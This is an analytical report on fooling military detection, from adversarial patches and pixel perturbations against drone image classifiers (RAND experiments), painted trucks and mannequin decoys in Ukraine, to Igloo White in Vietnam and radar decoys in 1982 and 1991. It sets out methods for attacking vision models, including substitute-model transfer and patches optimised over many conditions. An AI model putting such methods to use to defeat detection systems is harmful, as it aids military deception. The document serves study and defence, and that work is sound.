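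The attacker can use calculus, rather than random search, to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. Zhang and colleagues used a simple technique, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full *ε* in the direction that increases the loss.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each has the same small influence *w* on the score, changing them all by *ε* in a coordinated way shifts the score by 3,072 × *εw*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only √3,072 × *εw*, or about 55 × *εw*. The coordinated change therefore has about 55 times the effect of random noise. Real networks are not this simple, but the arithmetic explains how a model can classify a grainy picture correctly and still fail on one that looks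 perfect.

Secrecy was a weak defence in RAND's classifier experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers with full knowledge of the classifier reduced its accuracy to 8%, while those relying on guesswork reduced it to 18%. They also tested attackers with partial knowledge. Accuracy fell to 16% when attackers knew the training data but not the network's design, 15% when they knew the design but not the data, and 10% when they knew both but not the final weights. Attackers with partial knowledge built substitute models and computed their changes against those, and the changes usually worked on the original too.

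The experiment probably overstates how well an attacker would do if it had to guess how the drone's software works. The pictures came from a small and very uniform public collection, and the researchers suspected that this made the substitute unusually similar to the original. An army that had never seen Ukrainian drone footage would have a harder time, though it might recover the software from a crashed drone.

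### Why a pattern that works on a screen fails outdoors

Unlike the attackers in that experiment, who could change any pixel in the picture, a truck's owner can change only the truck. The usual approach is to compute a colourful patch, print it and attach it to the object. The patch covers a limited area, but it can change that area's appearance greatly because it does not have to be inconspicuous.

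Zhang and colleagues tested this on a Jeep in the high desert, using a camera drone. They trained three detectors on different sets of overhead pictures and computed patches with full knowledge of each detector, which is the best case for an attacker. When they added the patches to pictures digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three. They then printed the patches, fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) as it drove around.

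The printed patches disturbed the detectors at low altitude. In one sequence filmed from about 100 feet, the software identified the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height the effect disappeared, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. None of the three detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch, but all three usually detected an object.

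Painted patterns quickly become harder for a camera to resolve as distance increases. At 100 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip about 115 metres across. An 8-metre truck then spans about 130 pixels, and a 10-centimetre detail spans fewer than two. At a kilometre, the truck spans about 13 pixels and even a half-metre stripe spans less than one, so the stripes merge into grey. Bold stripes should therefore remain visible much farther away than a finely computed pattern, but at long range both do little more than change the truck's overall shade.

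Angle and light cause more trouble. A patch on the roof looks squashed from the side, and sunlight, shadow and mud alter its colours. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. The standard remedy is to compute a pattern that works on average over many conditions:

maximise the average over *t* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)), *y*)

Each *t* is one combination of distance, angle and lighting, and *δ* now covers only the area of the patch. A pattern chosen for its average performance is usually weaker in any one condition than a pattern made for that condition alone. The RAND team had already used a version of this method to make one of its patches work at different scales.

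Patches have worked better in other experiments. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du and colleagues put printed patches on or near cars and significantly reduced a detector's performance on aerial images. For *APRICOT* (2020), a collection of more than 1,000 photographs, Braunegg and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE photographed printed patches in public places. They concluded that keeping a patch working in uncontrolled conditions was very difficult but possible, occasionally even against a model the attacker had not seen. The *APRICOT* patches were designed to make detectors report objects that were not there, a possibility the RAND study left out.

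Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft could require a patch the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle. They added that even a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would leave one correct detection per hundred frames, or one every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is enough for software to follow the vehicle. This second argument assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next. The detector's misses would therefore tend to come in long runs, leaving equally long gaps in the track.

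The football-field estimate does not apply to a drone like the Hornet either, because an attack drone flies right up to its target. Patches worked at that range in the desert, but by then the software has presumably found the truck, and an operator may have approved it as a target. Newdick guesses that the stripes are meant for the earlier search, when a drone flies along a road looking for vehicles. A fine pattern is hardest to resolve at that stage.

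Crude methods also worked better in a separate RAND experiment on sound. Zhang and colleagues tested software that identified speakers from recordings of Mandarin with an average accuracy of 82%. A computed disturbance, inaudible to people, lowered accuracy to 70%, while adding ordinary static lowered it to 56% and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison was a little unfair because the computed disturbance was originally designed for software that transcribes speech. But the disturbance was also useless in practice, because recording noise and radio static destroyed it on the way to the receiver.

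### Dummy soldiers and inflatable tanks

A decoy is a worthless object that looks familiar to the detector, so the detector can be working exactly as its designers intended when it marks one. Stripes have the opposite effect, making a real target look unfamiliar.

In November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of mannequins in military gear at improvised positions along roads in Russian-occupied territory. The mannequins imitated mobile fire teams, the small air-defence crews that Russia deployed to protect its supply routes from drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) quoted the channel's analysts, who said this was probably an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves.

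That is an inference from the pictures, and nobody has reported whether any drone attacked a mannequin. The dummies would make sense even against drones without AI, because Ukrainian drone crews had been hunting real fire teams since at least May, and a person looking at a small, shaky picture could make the same mistake as a detector. The dummies might also lead an operator to send a drone by another route.

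Other decoys used that autumn had no particular connection with AI. In *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, Brüggmann (2026) reported that China was supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons standing in plain view near real ones that were much better hidden. A drone crew that finds the dummy may stop looking for the real weapon.

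Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should now aim such deception at the whole automated chain of sensors and software as well as at the enemy commander. He fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded a company that makes decoys, so he has combat experience and a commercial interest in them. He says the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal and that he has not observed it. He also expects a decoy's advantage to shrink once the other side has confirmed examples to train on.

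Human approval does not protect against decoys that fool the operator as well as the software. An operator can reject a tree stump that the software has marked as a soldier, but a mannequin in a helmet looks like a soldier to a person too.

### Retraining, heat and motion

The simplest way to counter a new paint scheme is to add pictures of it to the training data. Zhang and colleagues tried this approach on radar images, in which metal reflectors show up as bright spots. Simulated reflectors on top of vehicles lowered a detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100, and retraining on examples with reflectors raised it back to 56. This suggests that a crude trick can lose nearly all its value once the defender knows about it, although the test was run entirely on a computer and larger reflectors might have hidden the vehicles completely.

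Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like the striped trucks, so drones could be retrained to look for the pattern itself. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, warned in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that a system trained too hard on one pattern might mark a civilian vehicle with a similar logo, or something printed on a building, as a target. An army that fits its detector closely to stripes would also make it easier for its opponent to fool the detector with striped decoys.

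Dummies are harder to counter by retraining than painted trucks are. For painted trucks, developers only have to train the model to recognise trucks in more colours. To reject mannequins, the model must learn a difference between mannequins and soldiers that is visible in a few dozen pixels, and a rule that is too strict will also reject real soldiers who are standing still.

A thermal camera detects a warm engine whatever colour the truck is, and can help distinguish a soldier from a mannequin, which has no body heat. Marijan said that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that stripes would offer very little protection if the thermal camera did most of the detecting. Nick Reynolds of RUSI added that their effectiveness would also depend on whether the Russians combined the paint with thermal camouflage. Heat alone is not conclusive, because a truck parked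 for hours is cold and a decoy can contain a heater.

Motion is another check. A truck-sized object travelling along a road at 60 kilometres an hour is very probably a vehicle, even if the software cannot identify which kind. Checking for motion does not help with parked trucks or distinguish military trucks from civilian ones.

Combining these clues is difficult. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2018 accident in Arizona in which an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, its software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, although the sensors had detected her. Investigators reported that a revised program, which kept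 the earlier positions when the label changed, would have avoided the collision. A drone's software could likewise track a striped truck as one moving object even while its label switches between "truck" and "unknown".

Some defences made the models less accurate. The RAND team considered keeping spare models, each trained on a separate part of the data, so that an army could switch if an opponent stole the one in use. When the team split its data three ways, the resulting models were 10–12% accurate under attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels before the model processed them weakened the attacks but reduced the model's accuracy when not under attack by 20%.

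DARPA has run two programmes on the problem. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, sought defences that work against broad classes of attack, because a defence tuned to one attack often fails against others. It also produced shared software for testing such defences, and *APRICOT* came out of this work. The later SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) has the more practical aim of building a team that attacks American battlefield AI systems before an enemy does, using physical tricks, electronic warfare, cyberattacks (including data poisoning) and computed patterns.

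### How fast each side adapts

Humphreys expected any particular paint job to have a "brief shelf life". He said Ukraine would need to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern and the cycle would start again. Developers can generate some of these images by changing the paint on a computer model of a truck, so they need not all come from the front.

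Zhang and colleagues estimated that an army would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, hours to distribute it as a software update, and weeks to train people in new procedures. They could not estimate how long the first step, noticing that something is wrong, would take, because that depends on luck and on how often people check. This is likely to be the slowest step against anything that hides a target, since a missed truck produces no alarm. The striped trucks were an exception because photographs of them were all over social media within days, so Ukraine learned of the trick without having to discover its own misses.

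One truck can be repainted quickly, but Russia would have to put each new pattern on thousands of vehicles to protect them all, while Ukraine could send one update to every drone. Russia could avoid this cycle of repainting and updating by giving each truck a different pattern, and Newdick doubts that anyone knows how hard it would be to train against endless variations. Moore worried that programmers could spend enormous effort on one trick only for another to appear. But developers can also train a model on many random patterns, which should push it to rely on a truck's shape, since paint does not change that.

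Brave1 said that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers were adapting their systems in response. It gave no dates, so there are only expert estimates of how fast each side is adapting. There may also have been less to adapt to than the publicity suggested. In July, UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) noted that remote human operators were still flying the drones on the battlefield, and predicted that tricks of this kind would become common as AI took over more of the work.

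## Igloo White: the sensor network on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, 1967 to 1972

During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used Igloo White, a network of sensors that detected sound and ground vibration, to find trucks hidden from the air by trees. The trucks were carrying supplies to North Vietnamese forces in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of jungle roads through southern Laos. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam itself, and in September 1966 he ordered the military to develop a barrier against this traffic. Igloo White was the electronic part of that barrier and began operating in December 1967. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, puts the cost of its sensors, computers and other surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion, excluding running costs.

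### From sensor to strike

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings, usually of four to eight, along roads the Air Force already knew about. Some contained microphones and hung from their parachutes in the treetops. Others stuck in the ground like darts, and most of these measured vibration. The microphones could pick up sounds up to a kilometre away, about three times the range of the vibration sensors, but the vibration sensors were more reliable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes a network of some 20,000 sensors. That must be a total over several years, because batteries lasted only weeks and, according to Nalty, about 700 sensors were in place at the peak of the 1969–70 dry season and just over 800 a year later.

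The sensors' radio signals were weak, so aircraft circled over Laos around the clock to relay them to Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. There an Air Force unit called Task Force Alpha ran a surveillance centre with two IBM 360-65 computers, among the most powerful then available. (It gave up one of them in 1970 to save money.)

*Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968) describes the work at the centre in March 1968. Every five minutes a messenger brought each target assessment officer a new printout showing how long each sensor had been active in each of the last 50 minutes. The officer looked for activity that moved along a string of sensors at a steady speed. If two sensors 570 metres apart started responding two minutes apart, something was probably moving along the road at about 17 kilometres an hour.

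The length of the response gave a rough count. If a convoy moving at speed *v* keeps a sensor active for a time *T*, and the sensor responds to trucks within a distance *r* on either side, the length of the convoy is:

*L* = *vT* − 2*r*

At 17 kilometres an hour, a truck covers about 285 metres a minute. If a sensor with a range of 200 metres in each direction stayed active for three minutes, that would imply a convoy about 455 metres long. An officer might report it as five trucks, but three trucks driving farther apart would keep the sensor active just as long.

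The officer's report went to an airborne command post. Controllers there could send a forward air controller, a pilot who finds targets and directs strikes, to look for the trucks before bombers attacked. Later the Air Force also attacked without waiting for anyone to see the trucks. In an operation called Commando Bolt, the centre used a convoy's speed to predict when it would reach a chosen stretch of road, and jets bombed that stretch at night using radio navigation. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the Air Force used weapons that covered a whole zone because "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets".

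### What set the sensors off

Task Force Alpha looked for noise or vibration that moved along a road at the speed of a truck. Many other things could activate a single sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, especially frogs. Gatlin adds gunfire and American bombs, and notes that some faulty sensors kept activating when nothing was there.

Requiring a sequence of activations from several sensors removes most of these false alarms, but a large network still produces some. Suppose each sensor in a string of four is falsely active 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four are active at the minutes that fit a particular speed and direction is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Forty strings over a ten-hour night provide 24,000 starting minutes, which gives about 2.4 false convoys for each combination of speed and direction, or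 about 24 a night if officers accept ten combinations. In practice, false alarms are not independent. Thunder activates a whole string at once, which is easy to recognise, but a long storm can also hide a real convoy.

Between December 1967 and late March 1968, the centre sent the airborne command post 3,964 target reports about the main truck routes. Forward air controllers confirmed 446 of them, and aircraft attacked 370. Nobody checked most of the reports, so the low confirmation rate does not measure false alarms. In January, for instance, more than 1,100 went unconfirmed, mostly because of bad weather, a shortage of controllers, or strikes and other operations already under way. In 374 of those cases the pilot looked and saw nothing, while pilots confirmed 79 reports that month. Pilots who looked therefore found a target about one time in six, though they could easily miss trucks under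 trees at night.

A small trial in January 1970 is better evidence that the sensors detected real trucks. Crews carried receivers that picked up signals directly from two strings of sensors, and over ten days they recorded 31 signal sequences that looked like trucks. They investigated 15 of these and saw 31 trucks. *Igloo White July 1968* (Caine, 1970) reported that, in the Air Force's wider tests, the system was satisfactory for monitoring enemy supply routes.

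### Destroying the sensors and driving around them

The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, part of a declassified Air Force history from 1971, summarises what prisoners and defectors told American interrogators. Staff at stations along the trail briefed passing soldiers on what the devices looked like and where to expect them. Soldiers were to walk slowly, whisper, and cut firewood without snapping it. Anyone who found a sensor was to tell an officer or the station. Soldiers burned the sensors, stabbed them with bayonets, or turned them over and jammed their antennae into the ground.

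These instructions were partly mistaken. They treated the sensors mainly as microphones, although the most common type measured vibration. The soldiers also did not know that tilting a sensor far enough would switch it off. Still, several sources described similar briefings, which is fairly strong evidence that troops looked for sensors and destroyed them. The microphones also provided some evidence of this, including a recording the Air Force played to a Senate committee, in which a work crew chopped down a tree to reach a sensor and screamed as the tree fell on them.

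The North Vietnamese found sensors more easily as they learned how aircraft planted them. One of their generals said they could tell these flights from bombing runs because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the objects seemed to fall more slowly. Anti-aircraft guns also made the flights dangerous, and in February 1971 the Air Force temporarily stopped planting sensors near two of the main mountain passes.

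American strikes could also expose the sensors. A related network near the Cambodian border recorded 4,178 valid targets in a year, and artillery fired 7,469 shells in response, with six confirmed enemy deaths. The unit's final report said that the North Vietnamese had switched to other trails because repeated strikes had revealed where the sensors were.

Building other roads was the most effective and best-documented countermeasure. Sensors could monitor a road only after someone had found it and aircraft had planted them there. According to the 1971 history, sensor strings covered 3.5% of the Laotian roads that trucks could use. A few well-placed strings can detect a lot of traffic where roads converge, so the low figure alone does not prove that coverage was poor. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the North Vietnamese built one or two miles of new road a day even at the height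 of the bombing. They also floated fuel drums and watertight bags of supplies down rivers.

In late 1970 Task Force Alpha tried to catch these detours by arranging strings of sensors in bands across the direction of traffic, covering known roads and neighbouring valleys where new roads seemed likely. This still depended on guessing correctly where the next road would go.

### Animals, urine and tape recorders

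The evidence is weakest for the most colourful countermeasures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees, but it gives no source for either story.

Gatlin found that animals could activate the sensors. But a herd walking at 4 or 5 kilometres an hour would look more like marching soldiers than a convoy, so it might have wasted American attention without producing the sequence of activations that officers associated with trucks.

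The story that urine fooled the sensors makes sense only for the "people sniffer", a device that detected chemicals in sweat and urine. Urine could not have fooled a microphone or a vibration sensor. The story may well be true of the people sniffer, but it is weak evidence about the network that tracked trucks.

Retellings of Igloo White often describe the North Vietnamese using tape recorders to play truck noise to the sensors. Nalty mentions this only as a possibility, writing that once they had located a sensor they could deceive it, "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises". His note for this passage cites three books by journalists and no military record. The passage also covers several other points, so it is unclear how many of the three books support the claim about recordings.

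The 1971 history's section on enemy attempts to neutralise the sensors does not mention tape recorders or urine. This is only weak evidence against the story that they were used, because the prisoners and defectors were foot soldiers, and the history states that it cannot establish what truck units knew.

A recording would also have been a poor way to imitate a convoy. A loudspeaker in one place can activate nearby microphones, but it barely shakes the ground and does not produce a signal that moves down the road at 17 kilometres an hour. A recording would have been better at imitating a truck park, because analysts checked for those by switching on microphones and listening. In July 1971 Task Force Alpha began to allow strikes on suspected truck parks based on sound alone. As of that month it had called in two, with unknown results. Somebody on the trail may well have tried a tape recorder,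 but there is no good evidence that the trick was common or drew many bombs.

The North Vietnamese also did not jam the radio link between the sensors and the relay aircraft, the method that worried American planners most. Studies in 1966 had concluded that jamming could disrupt the link, but the planners accepted the risk because protecting the link would have delayed the project. American jamming later confirmed that the link was vulnerable. Investigators examined 29 episodes of interference in early 1971 and found that most of them probably came from B-52 bombers and their escorts, which were jamming missile radars on nearby frequencies. As of September 1971, Task Force Alpha knew of no enemy attempt to interfere electronically.

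### How many trucks

From late 1968, the Air Force attacked the trail in a series of campaigns called Commando Hunt. Seventh Air Force, the headquarters in Saigon that directed them, reported about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71.

The season's claim of 20,926 trucks hit in 203 days was hard to believe. Task Force Alpha estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. At the claimed rate of about 103 a day, the entire fleet would have been hit every 33 days. This was not strictly impossible, since the North Vietnamese could repair damaged trucks and bring in new ones. But General William Momyer, a former commander of Seventh Air Force, said that claims had at times been twice the enemy's total truck inventory.

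Most of the claims came from the crews of AC-130 gunships, large side-firing aircraft credited with 12,741 trucks that season. The gunships found most of their targets with their own night-vision and infrared equipment. Crews tried to videotape the results, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and analysts could verify no more than half of the reported hits. Even a real hit did not always destroy the truck. The commander of one special operations wing insisted that his crews claimed a kill only if the truck exploded or burned, but at night it could be hard to tell what was burning.

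The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75%, which would reduce a claim of 20,000 trucks to 5,000. The CIA said that its agents in the enemy's ranks contradicted the Air Force's numbers, but Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the discount as arbitrary. Senate subcommittee staff wrote in April 1971 that most officials discounted the claims by about 30%, and that the past year's total was far larger than the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam.

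Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later partly defended the Air Force's claims about how many trucks it had destroyed in Laos. He found that the claimed number roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. He said this did not prove the claims, only that there was no gross discrepancy to discredit them from the start.

Mark compared imports with trucks destroyed, but the headline totals also include damaged trucks. In early 1971, about half the claims were for destroyed trucks. If the same was true a year earlier, about 5,000 of the 10,000 trucks claimed in 1969–70 were counted as destroyed, which fits Nalty's figure of fewer than 6,000 imported a year from 1968 to 1970. The fit is weaker for 1970–71, when the claims doubled. Hanoi ordered many more trucks in 1971, but it was also preparing the offensive it launched in March 1972. Most of the Soviet trucks arrived at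 least six weeks before the offensive, and Nalty thinks they were more likely meant to cover future losses than to replace past ones.

The videotapes confirmed so few hits that the destroyed-or-damaged total for 1970–71 was probably much too high, perhaps by half or more. The 75% discount could be more accurate, but nobody has shown that it is.

Estimates of the cargo that got through varied even more. Seventh Air Force first reported that only 11.7% of the supplies entering Laos in the 1970–71 dry season had got through. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had run the office that analysed the war for the Secretary of Defense, suggested that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. Thayer was describing the campaign more generally, but differences in dates can hardly explain the gap.

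### When evasion looks like success

One reason for the disagreement is that an unmonitored road can make bombing look more effective. Suppose *N* trucks enter the trail, bombs destroy a share *k* of them, and a share *u* of the survivors leave by roads without sensors. The sensors at the known exits will then count:

*N*(1 − *k*)(1 − *u*)

An analyst who assumes that the sensors cover every exit will attribute all the missing trucks to bombing. If the true loss is 10% and 60% of the survivors take unknown roads, the sensors will count only 36% of the trucks that entered, and the apparent loss will be 64%. Improving the sensors on the known roads does not correct this error. The analyst needs other evidence, such as a ground patrol, a captured supply record or a count of wrecks in daylight.

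A sensor string could go quiet after an attack because the bombs had destroyed the convoy, because the drivers had pulled off the road and switched off their engines, or because the bombs had broken the sensors. If a decoy tape recorder had drawn the attack and the bombs had silenced it, the printout would have looked much like that of a destroyed convoy.

Task Force Alpha understood part of this problem and never recorded damage as confirmed from sensor data alone. The truck counts therefore depended on aircrews, who judged their own attacks, often through the same night-vision equipment they had used to find the target.

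A 1971 test of a new sensor shows how hard it was to escape this circularity. The sensor detected radio noise from the spark plugs of petrol engines, and Task Force Alpha placed 44 of them beside existing microphones and vibration sensors. The new sensors agreed with the old ones about 80% of the time. Evaluators attributed a further 12% of the sequences, all missed by the new sensors, to diesel vehicles, which have no spark plugs. This was reasonable because the North Vietnamese did use diesels, but a recording of truck noise would also have produced no spark-plug signal, so the evaluators could have mistaken it for a diesel truck.

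Using the two kinds of sensor together still improved detection. Analysts heard trucks 6% of the time when they switched on microphones at random in suspected truck parks, and 50% of the time when they did so only after a spark-plug sensor had responded. An opponent would have had to imitate both sound and radio noise to fool this combination.

### What the people in the chain caught and missed

People made decisions at almost every stage of Igloo White. They chose where to put the sensors, interpreted the printouts, decided which reports to investigate and looked for the trucks from the air. They were most successful at filtering out noise. An officer who knew a string of sensors could tell which one was faulty and recognise a storm on the printout. Crews aboard the relay aircraft could also listen to the microphones and recognise voices, gunfire and passing jets.

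The officers who assessed the sensor data seldom found out whether they had been right. Every assessment officer Gatlin interviewed wanted more feedback from the pilots. Without it, the officers lost confidence in their judgement and became less willing to report targets, especially when many sensors were active at once. This reluctance would have reduced false alarms but also let real convoys through on the busiest nights. Staff using modern software that combines many data sources can face the same difficulty if nobody tells them which of its results were wrong.

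Forward air controllers were the best protection against false targets because they could look at the road, but they were in short supply. Commando Bolt operated without their visual checks. Major General Alton Slay, who oversaw operations at Seventh Air Force, said afterwards that he did not think anyone could prove that Commando Bolt had killed a single truck. Visual checks did not guarantee honest reports either, and one special operations commander complained that the controllers were "telling commanders what they want to hear".

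Nobody reviewing the printouts could have caught the most serious failure. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, artillery and large stocks of supplies, much of which had come down the trail undetected. General Lucius Clay, the Air Force commander in the Pacific, asked his analysts how they had missed so much. One of them, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that they had wrongly assumed the network covered the roads adequately. The sensors had not failed, he said, but they covered only the roads the analysts knew about. He thought a sensor network could have detected the build-up, but only with far more sensors, and only if patrols and aircraft had first found most of the hidden roads. He considered the expense and loss of life this would have required prohibitive.

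## Decoys against radar-guided air defences

Unlike Igloo White, which listened for the noise of trucks, an air-defence radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up these pulses, so an opponent can send decoys to tempt the defenders into switching on their radars, which then become targets. Decoys can also use up the defenders' missiles and attention.

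### From echo to missile

An integrated air-defence network is a battle-management system that links radars, command posts, missile batteries and often fighters and guns. Search radars sweep the sky with pulses. If an echo returns after a time Δ*t*, the object's distance is:

*R* = *c*Δ*t*/2

Here *c* is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo that returns after one millisecond comes from an object 150 kilometres away. A command post merges the tracks from several radars and removes duplicates. It often identifies friendly aircraft by sending a coded radio challenge that they answer automatically. It assigns the hostile tracks to batteries or fighters.

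A battery usually has its own fire-control radar, with a narrow beam that follows a target closely enough to guide a missile to it. In some systems a computer on the ground works out the missile's course and radios steering commands to it. In others the missile homes in on the radar's echo from the target. Either way the radar has to keep transmitting until the missile arrives, unless the missile carries a small radar of its own, as some newer ones do.

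The radar's pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. At distance *R*, the strength of the pulse that reaches the aircraft and the strength of the echo that reaches the radar are therefore proportional to:

pulse: 1/*R*²  echo: *σ*/*R*⁴

The radar cross-section, *σ*, measures how strongly an object reflects radar. Because the echo fades much faster with distance than the pulse, an aircraft can usually detect a radar before the radar detects the aircraft. The pilot can then stay away, jam the radar or fire an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the radar's transmissions. A crew that keeps its fire-control radar switched off is much harder to find but cannot guide a missile, so a decoy can give it a reason to switch the radar on.

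A small drone can pass for a large one if it has a reflector inside. By the same formula, if the reflector makes *σ* 16 times larger, the radar receives the same echo from twice as far away.

To see how decoys use up a battery's time, suppose it can engage one target at a time, each engagement takes 30 seconds and an aircraft needs two minutes to cross its zone. The battery can fire at four aircraft. If four attackers arrive together with eight decoys, and the crew cannot tell them apart, it will on average fire at only one or two of the real ones. (Ballistic missiles can release decoys in space for the same reason.)

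### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

Israel lost 50 aircraft in the first three days of the October 1973 war, when its pilots had to support the army in the face of dense Egyptian and Syrian air defences. In April 1981 Syria began moving missile batteries into the Bekaa Valley in Lebanon, which restricted Israeli flights there. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) describes what followed, relying largely on the recollections of David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force.

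Israel had more than a year to study the batteries. It flew drones to find out which frequencies the batteries' radars and radios used, and its crews spent months practising on dummy sites in the Negev desert. The journalist Seymour Hersh later wrote that secret operations in May 1982 produced more data on the radars' frequencies and coverage.

Israeli troops advanced into Lebanon on 6 June 1982. Two days later Ivry learned that drones had spotted five more batteries moving from the Golan Heights to the valley, which brought the total to 19. He took this as a good sign, because Syria would hardly have moved them away from the approach to Damascus if it had expected a wider war. By the next morning Israel was following every battery, which was one of his conditions for attacking.

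The strike force set out at two in the afternoon. Syrian commanders ordered their own fighters to land, so that the missile crews could shoot at anything in the air. Israel sent drones in first, and the crews switched on their radars. F-4 Phantoms then fired anti-radiation missiles at the radars from a distance. Without its radar, a battery could not defend itself, and aircraft could return to bomb what was left. By Ivry's account, Israel destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours and lost no aircraft.

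Syria sent its fighters up again about 20 minutes into the attack. Israeli jamming cut the pilots off from the ground controllers who directed them, and Ivry says his pilots shot down about 26 fighters in half an hour. By the ceasefire on 11 June the total had reached 82, with no Israeli losses in air combat.

These figures come from the winning side, and other accounts differ. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* puts Syrian losses at 15 of the 19 batteries and 90 aircraft, and notes that details of the operation are still classified. According to MiGFlug's *Operation Mole Cricket 19*, the Syrians reportedly fired 57 SA-6 missiles at the drones and hit nothing. An SA-6 battery normally has 12 missiles ready to fire, so 57 would be almost the full load of five batteries. But MiGFlug is a commercial blog, and the source of its missile count is unclear.

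The decoys mainly helped by getting the Syrian radars to transmit at a moment Israel chose, when its Phantoms were in position to fire. Israel already knew where every battery was, so it did not need the decoys to find them. The decoys deserve only part of the credit, because jamming, rehearsal and the Syrian decision to ground the fighters also helped, and Ivry himself called the lack of losses "mainly luck".

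The battle is also poor evidence about automation as such, because people made the important decisions on the Syrian side. The crews saw hostile aircraft in a sky that their own fighters had just left, and switching on the radar was the obvious thing to do. (In 2007 Israel reportedly took a different route and broke into Syria's air-defence network itself.)

### Iraq's KARI network, 1991

KARI, built by the French company Thomson-CSF, was a much larger system. Its name is the French word for Iraq spelled backwards. According to Air Power Australia, it tied Soviet and European search radars, missiles and guns into one network. From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* counts over 500 radars at about 100 sites.

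The designers of Iraq's air-defence network had mainly Israel and Iran in mind, and the network could manage only 20 to 40 hostile aircraft. That might have been enough for a raid by either country, but in January 1991 Iraq faced an American-led coalition with hundreds of aircraft, many of them based to the south in Saudi Arabia.

A network that can hold 40 hostile tracks may keep working when 80 aircraft appear, but it may fail to track the extra ones, mix up neighbouring tracks, or fall behind and send batteries outdated positions. In each case, a decoy that takes up one of the tracks makes a bomber more likely to get through unnoticed.

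The Americans knew a good deal about the individual radars before the war because NATO aircraft had spent years recording the signals of Soviet-built air defences in Eastern Europe. Many of the same aircraft went to the Gulf, where their crews soon found similar defences, according to From Balloons to Drones. Anyone who also knew KARI's capacity could estimate how large a raid would swamp it.

The decoys were BQM-74Cs, small jet drones the US Navy normally used as practice targets. According to the website dstorm.eu, which gives the most detailed account of their use, two ground teams launched 37 of them on the first night of the air war as a diversion for the second wave of attacks. One team covered the Baghdad area and the other covered Basra and Kuwait City. The drones flew mostly in groups of three. Iraqi aircraft intercepted one group, and the rest flew more than 500 kilometres and circled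 over Baghdad for up to 20 minutes. When Iraqi radars searched for them, coalition aircraft attacked the radars with anti-radiation missiles.

At 630 kilometres an hour, the flight took about 48 minutes, so a drone could be in the air for over an hour. The 37 drones flew in timed waves, so KARI probably never had to track all of them at once. Together they would have filled most of its list.

According to the website, the strike aircraft destroyed the probing radars immediately. This is hard to verify, because a radar that goes quiet after a missile launch may have been destroyed, or its crew may have switched it off. Both outcomes protected the bombers equally well that night, but a crew that had only switched off its radar could fight again the next day. It is also uncertain how much the decoys contributed to the success, because F-117 stealth aircraft and Tomahawk cruise missiles had begun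 hitting Iraq before the second wave arrived.

### Gerbera and Parodiya

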